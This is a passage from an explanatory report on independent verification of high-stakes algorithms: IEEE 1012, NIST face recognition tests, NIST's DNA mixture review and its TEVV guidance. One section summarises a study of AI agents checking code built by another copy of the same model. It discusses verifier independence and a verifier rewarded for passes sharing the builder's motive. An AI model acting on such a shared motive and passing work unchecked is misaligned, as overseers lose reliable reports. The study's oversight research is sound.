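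The publicly described changes are modest. The new scope statement (IEEE, 2025) refers to more recent companion standards on how organisations develop and maintain systems. It no longer lists separate groups of processes for software implementation, support and reuse, which were in IEEE's *System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (2016). The standard still uses integrity levels and has grown from 260 pages to 309. Its keywords now include artificial intelligence, machine learning, software as a service, and Agile, a way of developing software in short cycles. These keywords indicate that IEEE means the standard to cover systems that use machine learning, but they don't explain how to test them.

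### IEEE-USA's policy

IEEE-USA, which represents the association's US members on public policy, wants this voluntary standard to become an expectation. In a 2020 position statement quoted by Matthews and colleagues, it called for high-risk AI systems to undergo independent verification and validation under IEEE 1012 before deployment, and recurring audits afterwards. The audits should cover the people who operate the system as well as the software, and government bodies should publish the reports on their own systems. In a 2021 letter to NIST, IEEE-USA called untested high-risk systems unreliable by default. Repeated audits make sense given that FST's code changed after its approval. IEEE has also suggested to NIST that integrity levels could determine how much risk management an AI system needs.

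IEEE-USA's later statement, *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is broader and less exact. It calls for proper vetting of any AI system likely to cause harm, and for a requirement that organisations carry out "AI audit assessments". It also asks the government to clarify whether outsiders may legally reverse engineer and evaluate proprietary systems. The statement no longer explicitly demands independent testing before deployment, and IEEE 1012 appears only through a footnote citing an article that IEEE-USA had published that August. That article, *How Should We Regulate AI?*, makes the full case for basing regulation on the standard's "time-tested strategies for risk management" (IEEE-USA).

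Matthews and colleagues fit the standard into a three-tier scheme. Take a welfare agency that is considering software to advise whether an applicant qualifies for benefits. The top tier is about values, such as what the agency wants the software for and which rights it has to respect. The next sets out the conditions under which people could reasonably trust it:

- Effectiveness: the software is fit for its purpose.
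- Competence: the people who run it have the necessary skills.
- Accountability: someone is responsible for each result.
- Transparency: those affected can get the information they need.

The bottom tier is the evidence that the conditions hold. Trials can show effectiveness, and records of training and past accuracy can show whether the caseworkers are competent. A record of who made each decision supports accountability, and a log of errors found and repaired supports transparency. IEEE 1012 belongs in this tier because it is a way of collecting evidence. Separating the tiers is useful because testing cannot fix a bad choice made in a higher tier. A program that enforces a harsh rule, such as cutting off people who miss one appointment, may still pass every check against its specification.

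### Bias, transparency, procurement and certification

IEEE has also written standards specifically for AI. One of them, IEEE 7001, covers transparency and is among seven standards on AI ethics and governance that IEEE has opened to the public, according to York University. IEEE-USA said in 2024 that IEEE 7001 provides a System Transparency Assessment for judging how transparent an existing system is, and a System Transparency Specification for setting transparency requirements before a system is built or bought. An assessor using these tools examines what people can find out about the system, not whether its answers are right.

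IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, was still a draft when IEEE-USA recommended it in 2024, but IEEE has since published it. According to the AI Standards Hub, its methods help users "certify how they worked to address and eliminate issues of negative bias". An assessor would therefore mostly examine a record of the developer's own efforts. This is very different from an outside test, though the record can be valuable, especially if it shows what the developer looked for and did not find.

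IEEE 3119, approved in 2025, guides public agencies through buying AI, from defining the problem to evaluating vendors and their products to monitoring the contract. It matters for independent testing mostly because agencies have more leverage before a sale, when a vendor is much more likely to open its software to testers than it is afterward. IEEE-USA has argued that governments should not buy AI systems that are shielded from independent checks.

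CertifAIEd, a certification programme covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, comes closest to requiring an outside check. According to IEEE's description, reproduced in Security Boulevard's *Understanding Risk Assessment Standards for Deploying Safe Secure AI Systems* (2023), the programme offers "certification guidance, assessment and independent verification". IEEE also says the mark will help to "grow product adoption", which gives applicants a commercial reason to want a pass. The profession of assessor is still developing. In a 2025 newsletter, IEEE noted that few academic programmes train AI ethicists and described projects to define the role in support of CertifAIEd.

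### A process without a pass mark

Testers could complete every task in IEEE 1012 and truthfully report that a DNA program falsely includes one non-contributor in 20, but the standard would not determine whether that rate is acceptable. IEEE warns that meeting its criteria does not automatically prevent loss of life or "financial or social loss".

IEEE 1012 sets no maximum error rate because it has to cover both reactor controls and payroll software, and no single rate would suit both. IEEE expects each project to define a reasonable body of evidence for itself. Matthews and colleagues add that testing under the standard would give courts most of what they need to apply the Daubert test, including an error rate. But somebody else has to decide what rate is acceptable. For DNA mixtures, a regulator or a forensic standards body could set a maximum rate of false inclusions for each kind of sample.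 Without such a limit, a laboratory could follow the process conscientiously and still decide for itself what counts as passing.

Testers may also check the paperwork and neglect the program. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) cautions that reviewers who look only at how the developers work, and never examine the software closely, cannot be sure that it is any good. This is a serious objection to the embedded arrangement, in which staff mainly check that colleagues followed procedure, but a much weaker one to IEEE 1012 as a whole, which includes tests of the product at several stages.

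### Software without a specification

Verification compares a system with its requirements, so it needs written requirements. For conventional DNA software, a statistician can write out the formula for the likelihood ratio, and a tester can check that the code follows it. But nobody specifies which patterns of pixels a face recognition network should use to decide that two photographs show the same person. The network learns those patterns from training data. The surrounding code may be correct while the network still misidentifies people because of the numbers it learned, and a tester cannot trace a requirement to any particular one of those numbers.

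The best reply is that requirements can describe results. A buyer can set a maximum rate of false matches for each group of people and each quality of photograph without knowing the network's internals. Black-box testing can then check whether the system meets that limit. IEEE has more specific work under way. One project on deep learning in manufacturing (IEEE) covers accuracy, bias and drift. Another is a general method for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy, and its working group (IEEE) approved the first draft in April 2026.

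This reply works well for a tool with one measurable job, but less well for a general-purpose model, whose users keep finding new uses for it, so no list of requirements is ever complete. IEEE-USA seems to recognise this difficulty. In a 2023 statement, it asks the government for ways to identify features of AI systems that could cause current testing methods to mislead decision makers.

### Who pays

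Matthews acknowledged in her workshop presentation that independent verification and validation takes substantial time and resources. She thinks the vendor should pay for it, and that doing the general work once would make later cases easier because defence experts could concentrate on what is specific to each case. Integrity levels also save money because the more demanding tasks aren't required for low-risk software.

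Matthews and colleagues make no exception for small organisations. This is consistent, since an error harms a defendant equally whether the developer is small or large, but it is a problem for an open-source program such as EuroForMix, which has no licence fees to pay for the work. A strict rule could leave laboratories with only the commercial products. The benefit is also hard to estimate. STRmix's developers can point out that ordinary use and recalculation found all 14 of its known faults, and Matthews and colleagues do not estimate how many more a full review under IEEE 1012 would find.

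The two sides at least agree that someone should read the code in some circumstances. Matthews and colleagues consider access to source code typically necessary. IEEE's list of substitutes for finished software is less strict, and puts black-box testing ahead of recovering the code.

### When an AI agent writes the software

AI agents can now do much of this checking, which may bring the cost down. But they can also write the software, which raises the question of whether an agent is independent of another copy of itself. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts IEEE's three kinds of independence to AI agents. Technical independence means that the verifying agent must not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and it may also be a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's program cannot start, configure or stop the verifier. The paper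 replaces financial independence with independence of incentives, because a verifier rewarded when the software passes has the same motive as the builder.

Their experiment tested technical independence. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, along with its own tests for each. The researchers used 46 deliberately faulty versions of the services, each with one small edit that a basic set of tests did not catch. They then compared how many of these faults each tester's tests detected. One tester was the same model in a fresh context, without access to the builder's conversation. It wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the builder's program and added more. Another tester followed the same procedure with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times.

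On average, the builder's own tests caught 85.1 percent of the faults, and tests by the same model in a fresh context caught 95.4 percent. The fresh context did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on one, and they tied on 34 (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). The advantage came from the booking and documents services, and there was no difference on equipment loans.

In one of the missed faults, the payment service tied a request to the session instead of the user, so it failed to recognise a repeated request from the same user in a new session. The builder programmed this behaviour correctly but never tested it, and its tests would have passed the faulty version. The builder's final programs were correct in all 15 runs, so its incomplete tests would have mattered only later, when somebody changed the code.

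GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder, at 85.1 percent. It did worse than the fresh copy of Claude on 13 faults and better on none. This is weak evidence against the idea that testers should use a different model. Sion and April point out that with only one pair of models they cannot separate the effect of a different provider from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 also used only a little over half as many tokens, the units of text that models process, so it may have done less work. More importantly, a different model should help most when the builder has misread the specification and a copy of it would make the same mistake. The builder never misread a specification, so the experiment could not test this. The experiment also did not vary who controlled the verifier or what the verifier stood to gain.

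Independent testing also produced false alarms. Matthews and colleagues argue that verification and validation can at worst miss an error, not introduce one. That is true of the software under test, but the verdict on it can still be wrong. A release gate acting on the raw results would have blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs with the same-model verifier. Most of the false alarms came from the researchers' test equipment, which ran certain tests without the inputs they needed and recorded them as failures. With that corrected, the gate would still have blocked eight correct programs, or two if it counted only valid tests.

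The builder exposed the problem when it rejected the supposed faults and explained that the tests had run without their arguments. It left its program unchanged. Testers who never heard a developer's answer might have taken much longer to notice. IEEE's classical arrangement keeps the two organisations separate but in close contact, and this episode supports keeping that contact.

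## Which high-stakes algorithms does NIST test itself, and what has it found?

IEEE writes a procedure for testing and leaves others to carry it out. NIST also publishes guidance on testing AI, but it does some testing itself, and the amount varies greatly by field. Its staff run face recognition programs on NIST's own collections of photographs. For DNA mixtures, their main contribution is a review of published evidence, and they did not run the programs for it. In digital forensics, which recovers evidence from phones and computers, they have set tests for both the software and the people who use it.

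### Face recognition on images the developers never see

A developer that wants a score sends its program to NIST, whose staff run it on photographs held there. The developer never sees these photographs, so it cannot tune the program to them or pick the ones that suit it. This comes close to the separation of staff, management and money that IEEE describes, because NIST chooses the tests and publishes the scores. However, the test is purely black-box, so NIST's staff learn how often a program errs but not why.

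NIST called this programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test until it split the work into two evaluations. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) now covers programs that establish identity, and the second covers programs that analyse face images for other purposes.

The simpler identity task is to compare two photographs, such as a traveller's face and the one in a passport. (The industry calls this verification, but IEEE uses that word for something else.) The program gives the pair a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the pair counts as a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the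 false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so either rate is of little use without the other.

Searching a database is harder. Suppose the database holds N people, and every comparison has the same false match rate, FMR, independently of the others. The chance that a search for someone who is not in the database produces at least one false match is then:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With a false match rate of one in a million, a passport gate would accept one impostor in a million. In a database of 12 million people, the same rate would produce an average of 12 false matches per search, and nearly every search would produce at least one. Developers can partly correct for the size of the database, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but an algorithm that does well at a passport gate may still do poorly in a police search. NIST therefore measures searches separately. The false positive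 identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the database that return a match. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right person.

These tests are large. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photographs of 12.3 million people, plus three smaller sets of less controlled photographs.

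On good photographs, the best programs miss very few people. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that NIST had evaluated more than 300 search algorithms from over 100 developers by February 2023, and that the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives the Japanese company NEC a false negative identification rate of 0.15 percent, or about 15 misses in every 10,000 searches for people who are in the database. That figure applies at a particular false positive rate, and a vendor could get fewer misses from the same program by lowering the threshold for a match and accepting more false positives.

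The rankings change often. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the leaders in comparing pairs of photographs in March 2026 were largely the same as in January, except for a strong new algorithm from the American company ROC. In August, Idemia announced that it ranked first in most of NIST's database searches.

### Unequal error rates

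Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups of people. In December 2019, NIST published a study of these differences in nearly 200 face recognition algorithms. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China did not have high false positive rates for East Asian faces, so photo quality cannot fully explain the differences. Training data may well be part of the explanation.

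False positive rates differ more between groups than false negative rates do. False positives also do more harm to innocent people, because they can make a suspect of someone who was never there, whereas a false negative may let a wanted person through. If an operator sets a threshold that gives one false match in a million for one group, a group with a rate a hundred times higher would have one in 10,000.

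These figures are too old to apply to a program submitted in 2026. They still give buyers a good reason to ask for each group's false positive rate, measured on the version they will receive and at the threshold they intend to use, because an average over all groups won't show how the groups differ.

### What the face tests leave out

Most of NIST's test photographs are much better than a frame from a shop's ceiling camera. In a 2017 competition, NIST did evaluate 41 algorithms from 16 developers on press and social media photographs and on faces in surveillance video. But vendors tend to advertise scores from tests on mugshots, visa photographs and border crossing images. A program that misses 0.15 percent of people in a mugshot test could miss far more in dark or blurred video.

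The tests also leave out the person who looks at the results. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes two ways to run a search. In identification, the threshold is above zero, and the program returns only faces that score above it. In investigation, the threshold is zero, and the program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. Police often search the second way, and an officer chooses from the list.

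If the person in the picture is not in the database, a search with no threshold still returns a full list of innocent people. The false positive rate is then 100 percent by design, and the officer is the only safeguard. If the person is in the database, the search counts as a success as long as the right face is somewhere on the list, even if an officer picks the wrong one. Testing the software alone is a reasonable way to compare vendors, but a police department needs to know how often its officers and the software together name the wrong person.

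### A review of DNA software, not a trial of it

For DNA mixtures, NIST instead reviewed the scientific foundations of interpretation. Butler and colleagues, a team of six, began meeting in September 2017. In 2018 Congress directed NIST to carry out such reviews of forensic methods and funded them. Thirteen outside experts advised the team at first, including Eugene Lien of the New York laboratory that had built FST. The team gathered 72 published studies of probabilistic genotyping software, 20 summaries of laboratories' internal validations, 20 studies that compared laboratories, and proficiency test results covering more than 150,000 comparisons.

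The team did not run the programs for the review, but Butler and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which two team members, Hari Iyer and Peter Vallone, worked with Sarah Riman to compare two of them. The three ran 428 mixtures of DNA from two to four people through STRmix and EuroForMix. The programs distinguished contributors from non-contributors about equally well, but their likelihood ratios sometimes differed enough to change the verbal label on the result, mostly when a minor contributor had left little DNA or the mixture included more people.

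The review's central finding is that how reliable the analysis is depends on the sample. Analysts do very well on most proficiency tests, but these usually involve two people and plenty of DNA. Results were much worse on a four-person mixture in which some alleles had dropped out. Participants estimated three to five contributors, reported likelihood ratios from 10^2 to 10^28, and made seven false exclusions. They used several programs and different hypotheses, so the software alone does not explain the spread, though a defendant is affected by the result of the whole process.

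Other comparisons help to separate the causes of disagreement. When three laboratories ran STRmix on identical input files from 265 samples, more than 92 percent of the likelihood ratios agreed to within a factor of 10. Greenspoon and colleagues found much weaker agreement when they compared STRmix with TrueAllele on 48 mixtures. Only 79 of 152 pairs of ratios were within a factor of 100, and 40 differed by a factor of at least 10,000. For one four-person mixture, TrueAllele gave a ratio below one in ten million, strongly favouring exclusion, while STRmix gave one above a million, strongly favouring inclusion.

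The developers have a fair reply to that alarming case. Greenspoon and colleagues judged that only 14 of the 152 differences were likely to affect the conclusion about a person. If one program gives a ratio of 10^20 and the other 10^25, both support inclusion overwhelmingly. Butler and colleagues accept this point for very large ratios, but say the same relative difference matters much more when the ratio is below 100.

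The laboratory's equipment can matter as much as the program. In another study, scientists used the same software to interpret samples that they had measured on both a rapid DNA machine and a standard instrument. For 9 of 30 samples, the ratios appeared to differ by a factor of at least 10 billion. (The rapid machine was there for research, and the review does not recommend it for mixtures.)

### The factors that affect reliability

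Butler and colleagues use the term "factor space" for the whole range of conditions likely to occur in real cases. They list the factors in six areas and warn that the list is incomplete:

| Area | Factors |
|---|---|
| The measured DNA profile | Position, shape and height of the peaks; balance between a person's two alleles; stutter; occasional three-allele patterns |
| The sample | Number of contributors; alleles they share; total DNA and the amount from each person; mixture ratio; degradation; stutter that resembles a minor contributor; alleles that drop out or appear by chance |
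| The laboratory and analyst | Processing methods; typing kit; repeat tests; number of copying cycles; instrument; peak threshold; training; decisions on whether a sample is suitable; allele frequencies; correction for shared ancestry |
| The statistical model | Whether it uses peak heights; settings specific to the laboratory, such as drop-out rates; how testers construct and use non-contributor profiles |
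| The software | Method of calculation; number of iterations; diagnostic checks |
| The case | Hypotheses and assumptions |

A code review would cover the software and much of the statistical model, but could not show whether an analyst had chosen a suitable threshold or counted the contributors correctly. The factors also interact, so a threshold that makes little difference to a strong two-person sample might decide the result for a faint four-person one, as it may have done in the Hillary case.

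The review has a separate chapter on how DNA reaches an object. It points out that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can give very similar likelihood ratios but mean quite different things in a trial.

### Can outsiders judge reliability from public data?

Butler and colleagues conclude that publicly accessible validation data is not detailed enough for them to judge how reliable DNA mixture software is. Laboratories often publish graphs without the individual likelihood ratios, or leave out how many alleles the contributors shared. Some summaries omit the number of samples or state it inconsistently. Butler and colleagues suggest 14 items that a reviewer would want for each test, including the true number of contributors, the number the analyst assumed, the amount and condition of the DNA, the reported ratio and the program's settings. They add that missing information does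 not mean a laboratory did anything wrong.

Privacy is one reason for the gaps. Validation data contains real people's genetic profiles, and NIST said when it announced the draft review that this partly explains why laboratories are reluctant to publish. The final version recommends sharing profiles only with the donors' explicit consent.

A validation study from the Idaho State Police shows how much outsiders can learn when a laboratory publishes the details. In *NISTIR-8351 Draft Report Second Public Comment Period*, the laboratory's director, Gamette (2021), defended its validations as robust and critically reviewed. NIST (2021) published the study among the comments on the draft. It covers 143 DNA mixtures of two to four people. The laboratory used STRmix to compare each mixture with 100 people whose DNA it had used in the study and 200 simulated non-contributors.

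The highest ratio for a supposed non-contributor, about 10^18, resulted from a mislabelled sample, and the person had actually contributed. The next highest, about 4 million, was a false inclusion in a faint four-person mixture. The non-contributor's profile was about 73 percent similar to the main contributor's, and the two shared at least one allele at every place tested. The study attributes the result to a chance resemblance and concludes that STRmix performed as expected.

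That explanation is plausible, but the published numbers allow a further check. At most 1 in x non-contributors should get a ratio above x. The study made roughly 42,000 comparisons with non-contributors, so a ratio as high as 4 million should turn up in no more than about one such study in 100. The Idaho result may have been chance, or the two people may have been related, which would break the assumption behind the rule. The program may also overstate the evidence in very faint mixtures. One result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it would be worth looking for similar results in other laboratories' data. The Justice Department's verbal scale describes a ratio of 4 million as "very strong support" for inclusion, although this person had not contributed to the mixture.

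### From the 2021 draft to the final review

NIST released the draft on 9 June 2021 and received 63 sets of comments, almost 450 pages in all, before publishing the final version on 19 December 2024 (NIST, 2024). In the draft, NIST stated that there was "not enough publicly available data" to assess reliability independently. In the final version, it instead criticizes the public validation data for lacking detail. This is a fairer description of a field with 72 published studies, but an outside reviewer still has much the same difficulty assessing reliability.

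A more important change was to the review's aim, which had been to use public data to assess the reliability of DNA mixture interpretation. In comments that NIST published, Peter Gill, a forensic geneticist at the University of Oslo, supported the review's call for more data but saw a paradox. The draft defined a reliable result as a consistently accurate one but also accepted that no true likelihood ratio exists, so there was nothing to compare the program's answer with.

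Butler and colleagues largely accepted this. In the final version, they say that it was not feasible to assess the reliability of these ratios overall, and that more detailed public data would not have changed this. Testers can still count errors in samples with known contributors, but they can't turn the results into one verdict for every program and sample.

The revised report also adds a statement that probabilistic genotyping is the "best available tool" for interpreting mixtures, provided that validation data from samples of similar complexity supports its use. Another new recommendation is that SWGDAM and OSAC, a NIST-administered organisation for forensic standards, set minimum requirements for validation data and recommend publishing it. The draft's remark that nobody had established a threshold for acceptable reliability is no longer among the key findings, though nobody has established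 one since.

### IEEE-USA's objection

Some critics thought the draft too lenient. In a comment letter dated 18 November 2021, which NIST published, IEEE-USA argued that courts and laboratories should consider DNA software reliable only after independent verification and validation under IEEE 1012. It reasoned that the software belongs at the standard's highest integrity level because a wrongful conviction is a catastrophic failure, but acknowledged that there was no consensus on the level yet. It also objected that nearly all the peer-reviewed studies of STRmix and TrueAllele came from the developers' employees or from laboratories that need courts to accept the software.

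IEEE-USA asked NIST to state that IEEE 1012 applies to DNA software, to require independent studies in its finding on evidence, and to add independence to the list of influencing factors. In the final finding, NIST calls for detailed data from validation experiments, comparisons between laboratories and proficiency tests, but it does not require independence or include it in the list of factors. Leaving it off the list is defensible because the identity of the tester does not change a likelihood ratio, but the omission from the finding is harder to defend, since a developer's choice of samples can change how reliable a program appears. Butler and colleagues do suggest further comparisons between laboratories that are independent of the software's developers.

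The letter also challenged the idea that software can be "generally" reliable. A mobile phone is reliable, but it may not work in a tunnel. IEEE-USA wanted NIST to catalogue how courts use DNA software and compare the samples in those cases with the samples in published studies. The final review agrees that it is inappropriate to apply a general statement about reliability to a specific case. But it keeps to the draft's scope and does not include the catalogue, which would probably have been most useful to judges.

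### The developers' and laboratories' objections

Others thought the draft too harsh. ESR, the New Zealand institute that develops STRmix, summed it up as "No problems found, no solutions offered" in its *Second response to NISTIR 8351-DRAFT DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2021). ESR pointed out that the draft had not identified an error in any program, an unpublished limitation or a deficient validation. OSAC's *Human Forensic Biology Subcommittee Response to NIST DNA Mixture Interpretation Foundation Review* (2021) also raised concerns about the draft's treatment of validation, reporting and testimony.

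ESR's point is a good answer to anyone who cites the review as proof that the software is faulty, but it is a much weaker defence of the software. The reviewers did not run the programs as part of this work and often lacked the data behind the published graphs, so they had little chance of finding an error like the one in EuroForMix.

ESR also said that only two outside organisations had asked for its data, and that neither had given it any feedback. One of the two, Brooklyn Defender Services, denied this in its own comment to NIST, saying it had never received data from ESR and believed the remark referred to a NIST working group. Members of that group had asked one of STRmix's developers for data from an unpublished study of mixtures of simulated siblings. The defenders expected the study to show a serious danger in ignoring family relationships. A public dataset would have avoided this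 dispute, whichever account is correct.

In their preface, Butler and colleagues replied to the main themes of the comments rather than line by line, and maintained that people should be able to judge the data for themselves.

### Digital forensics: testing the tools and the examiners

In digital forensics, NIST supplies much of what others need to run tests. One of its projects develops test criteria and test sets for forensic software. A tester might, for example, put 100 known messages on a phone, delete 20, and check how many the software recovers and whether it changes any of them. The project also maintains the National Software Reference Library, a large archive of published software that helps investigators set aside ordinary program files on a seized computer.

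NIST also designed a study of the examiners who use these tools. It announced the study in June 2020 as the first large-scale "black box" study in the field, meaning that researchers would judge only the examiners' answers, not their methods. Participants downloaded a virtual phone and a virtual computer that NIST had built around two invented cases, a possible homicide and a possible theft of intellectual property. The test took about two hours and was due to stay open for about three months. Among other things, participants had to find the identification number of a vehicle that had connected to the phone by Bluetooth and say what a photograph of a black Labrador revealed about its location.

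Participants could use any forensic software they liked. This makes the study more realistic than the face recognition tests, because it measures people and software together, but you can't tell from the score alone whether a wrong answer came from the person or the software. The participants were also volunteers, and examiners who doubt their skills may be less likely to sign up, which would make the field look better than it is.

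NIST planned to publish only anonymous, combined results for the whole field and for sectors within it, which probably encouraged people to take part. But an average for the profession would not help a court much with a particular examiner, who may be far better or worse, or with a phone model released after the study. Barbara Guttman, who led the research, acknowledged that phones and apps change.

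### What "NIST tested" means

NIST does not license or certify any of these products, and Butler and colleagues note that it cannot make laboratories publish their data. Some bills in Congress would widen the agency's role. For now, a developer can sell face recognition or DNA software in the United States without passing a NIST test, and no one has to stop using a program because it scored poorly.

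NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) warns that naming a product does not imply that NIST recommends it or considers it the best available.

Vendors nevertheless use good scores in their marketing. ROC (2025) announced that its results "demonstrate more than technical superiority" and presented its algorithm as the leading American one for "mission-critical applications". *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (SecurityWorldMarket, 2026) reports Idemia's claim to first place in the two search scenarios that matter most in operation. Both companies may well have earned their rankings, and NIST runs enough separate tests for several vendors to come first in something. NIST measured the accuracy of a submitted program on particular sets of images, but a product's suitability for critical work also depends on the customer's cameras, threshold and staff, which NIST did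 not test.

A police department considering such a product should therefore ask which version NIST tested, on what kind of image, against how large a database and at what false positive rate. If the department plans to search with stills from street cameras and let a detective choose from the list of possible matches, it will learn very little of what it needs to know from a first-place ranking in mugshot searches.

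## How does NIST advise others to test AI systems?

NIST cannot test every product in every setting, so it also advises organisations on how to design their own tests. This is a newer role. NIST says in a draft paper on AI measurement that its earlier evaluations, in fields such as biometrics and robotics, focused mostly on accuracy and robustness. As AI's effects on society grew, researchers came to see that it was essential to measure other properties too, such as bias.

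Those properties depend heavily on how people use a system. NIST can measure a face recognition program's false match rate on a set of mugshots once, for everybody. But a hiring tool's fairness depends on the job, the applicants and how the recruiter uses the scores, so NIST would have to repeat the test for every employer.

NIST refers to ways of checking an AI system collectively as TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). Its TEVV guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. NIST also still does its own testing. In July 2026 it unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that is meant to grade models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

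### Measurement in the AI Risk Management Framework

Most of the later guidance builds on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which divides risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Measure, an organisation picks metrics for its most significant risks first, records any risk it will not or cannot measure, and documents its test sets and tools. It also has to show that the system performs acceptably in conditions similar to those in which people will use it, and to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which the developer built it.

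A crime laboratory that followed this advice could not approve a DNA program for faint four-person mixtures if it had tested the program only on clean two-person mixtures. But NIST leaves the laboratory to decide which risks are significant and what performance is acceptable.

NIST asks organisations to involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors" in regular assessments. The "and/or" lets a company comply by using a colleague from another team, which is roughly the internal arrangement that IEEE ranks near the bottom for independence. NIST recommends independent review because it can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, but it does not insist on much independence.

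The same part of the framework advises consulting users, outside experts and affected communities as necessary, given the organisation's tolerance for risk. As with IEEE's exception for finished software, the risk the organisation tolerates may fall on somebody else.

### The 2025 outline for a testing standard

In March 2025 NIST started a project to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it gives to standards bodies as a starting point. One of the two topics was testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposed a general framework for a TEVV standard but left out prescriptive test methods because the field was changing too quickly to standardize them.

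The outline is most useful for its definitions. Evaluation, the broadest term, covers any documented way of determining how far a system meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and NIST defines them much as engineers do elsewhere. Testing is one method of evaluation and must follow a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. For example, scoring a chatbot on 1,000 fixed questions is testing, while interviewing a company's employees about how the chatbot changed their work is evaluation but not testing.

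Validation, as NIST defines it, requires knowing the use, the context and the user's requirements. A vendor therefore can't fully validate a product for a customer whose circumstances it doesn't know. The customer knows those circumstances but lacks the developer's understanding of the model. When resellers and service providers are also involved, perhaps no one knows enough to fully validate the product alone.

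NIST also explains why familiar engineering methods work badly on AI. Engineers normally test the parts of a system separately and then test how they fit together. With a large model, it is hard to predict how its behaviour will affect the software built on top of it, and people may treat the system differently once it is in use. Evaluators often get probabilities when they wanted a definite answer. The results also go out of date, because the system's surroundings change and some systems continue to learn.

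Testers also face a trade-off between repeatable measurements and meaningful ones. Suppose a welfare agency wants to know whether applicants are satisfied with an automated adviser. It could count how many finish the online form, which is easy to repeat, but people may finish a form despite hating the experience. A survey measures satisfaction more directly but gives less precise results. NIST warns that narrowing a concept to make it easier to measure can make a test more reliable but less valid. It gives the example of an organisation that sets out to assess a system's security but examines only the model. The findings would miss the infrastructure around it.

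The outline gives less detail about who should do the work. It lists "independence of the assessors", along with resources and support, as a topic on which the standard should give guidance. NIST does not define independence or divide it into staff, management and money, as IEEE does.

Work on the standard has been slow. At the end of July 2026, NIST had only an outline on TEVV, although that month it had published a full draft on the project's other topic, public documentation of models and datasets. The NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium now has a task group for the TEVV draft. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the consortium was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026, when NIST renamed and expanded it and broadened its focus from safety evaluation to measurement for "AI innovation and adoption".

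When the draft is done, NIST plans to send it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor. The final standard could therefore be stricter about independence than the outline, or omit the subject.

### The TEVV-Athlon: Events, Tools and Blocks

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2) gives organisations a procedure for testing AI systems. NIST released it as a draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. An AI system goes through several events, as an athlete does in a decathlon. The organisation tests the system through a set of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks. The Blocks relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure.

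*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation first sets out its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. It then decides what to measure and how, takes the measurements, and works out what the results mean for the decision it has to make.

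Suppose a crime laboratory used the four stages to decide whether to adopt a new DNA program for three-person mixtures. In the first stage, it might make avoiding false inclusions its main objective. In the second, it could plan an Event in which its analysts interpret 50 mixtures made from known donors. Its Tool could be a script that compares each mixture with 100 people who did not contribute to it. The laboratory would use the data for a Block on false inclusions, and other Blocks might cover missed contributors and disagreement between analysts.

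In the third stage, the laboratory would have 5,000 comparisons with non-contributors. By the 1-in-x rule for non-contributors, no more than about five of these should produce a likelihood ratio above 1,000. If the laboratory found 20, it would have good reason to suspect that the program overstates the strength of the evidence. In the fourth stage, it might notice that nearly all 20 came from samples with very little DNA. It could then set a minimum amount of DNA for using the program, and run a new test to check that the problem disappears above that minimum.

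This would be a good outcome, and better than a simple pass or fail, but it depends on the first stage. Another laboratory might start with the goal of clearing its backlog, measure how many hours the program saves per case, and complete all four stages without learning much about false inclusions.

NIST anticipates some of the ways a test can mislead. According to Marks, the draft discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can become less reliable once it is a target. For example, a developer may improve a system's benchmark score without making the system better at the real task. To address this, NIST recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in the real world.

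This helps against a developer who tunes a product to one known test. It helps less against an organisation that picks easy tests, because the organisation can pick several easy ones. NIST's announcement of the draft does not mention independent assessors. NIST invited comments from all stakeholders, but its examples were organisations that conduct evaluations and people who use the reports, such as procurement specialists and business decision-makers. It did not name the people the systems make decisions about.

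### ARIA's three levels of testing

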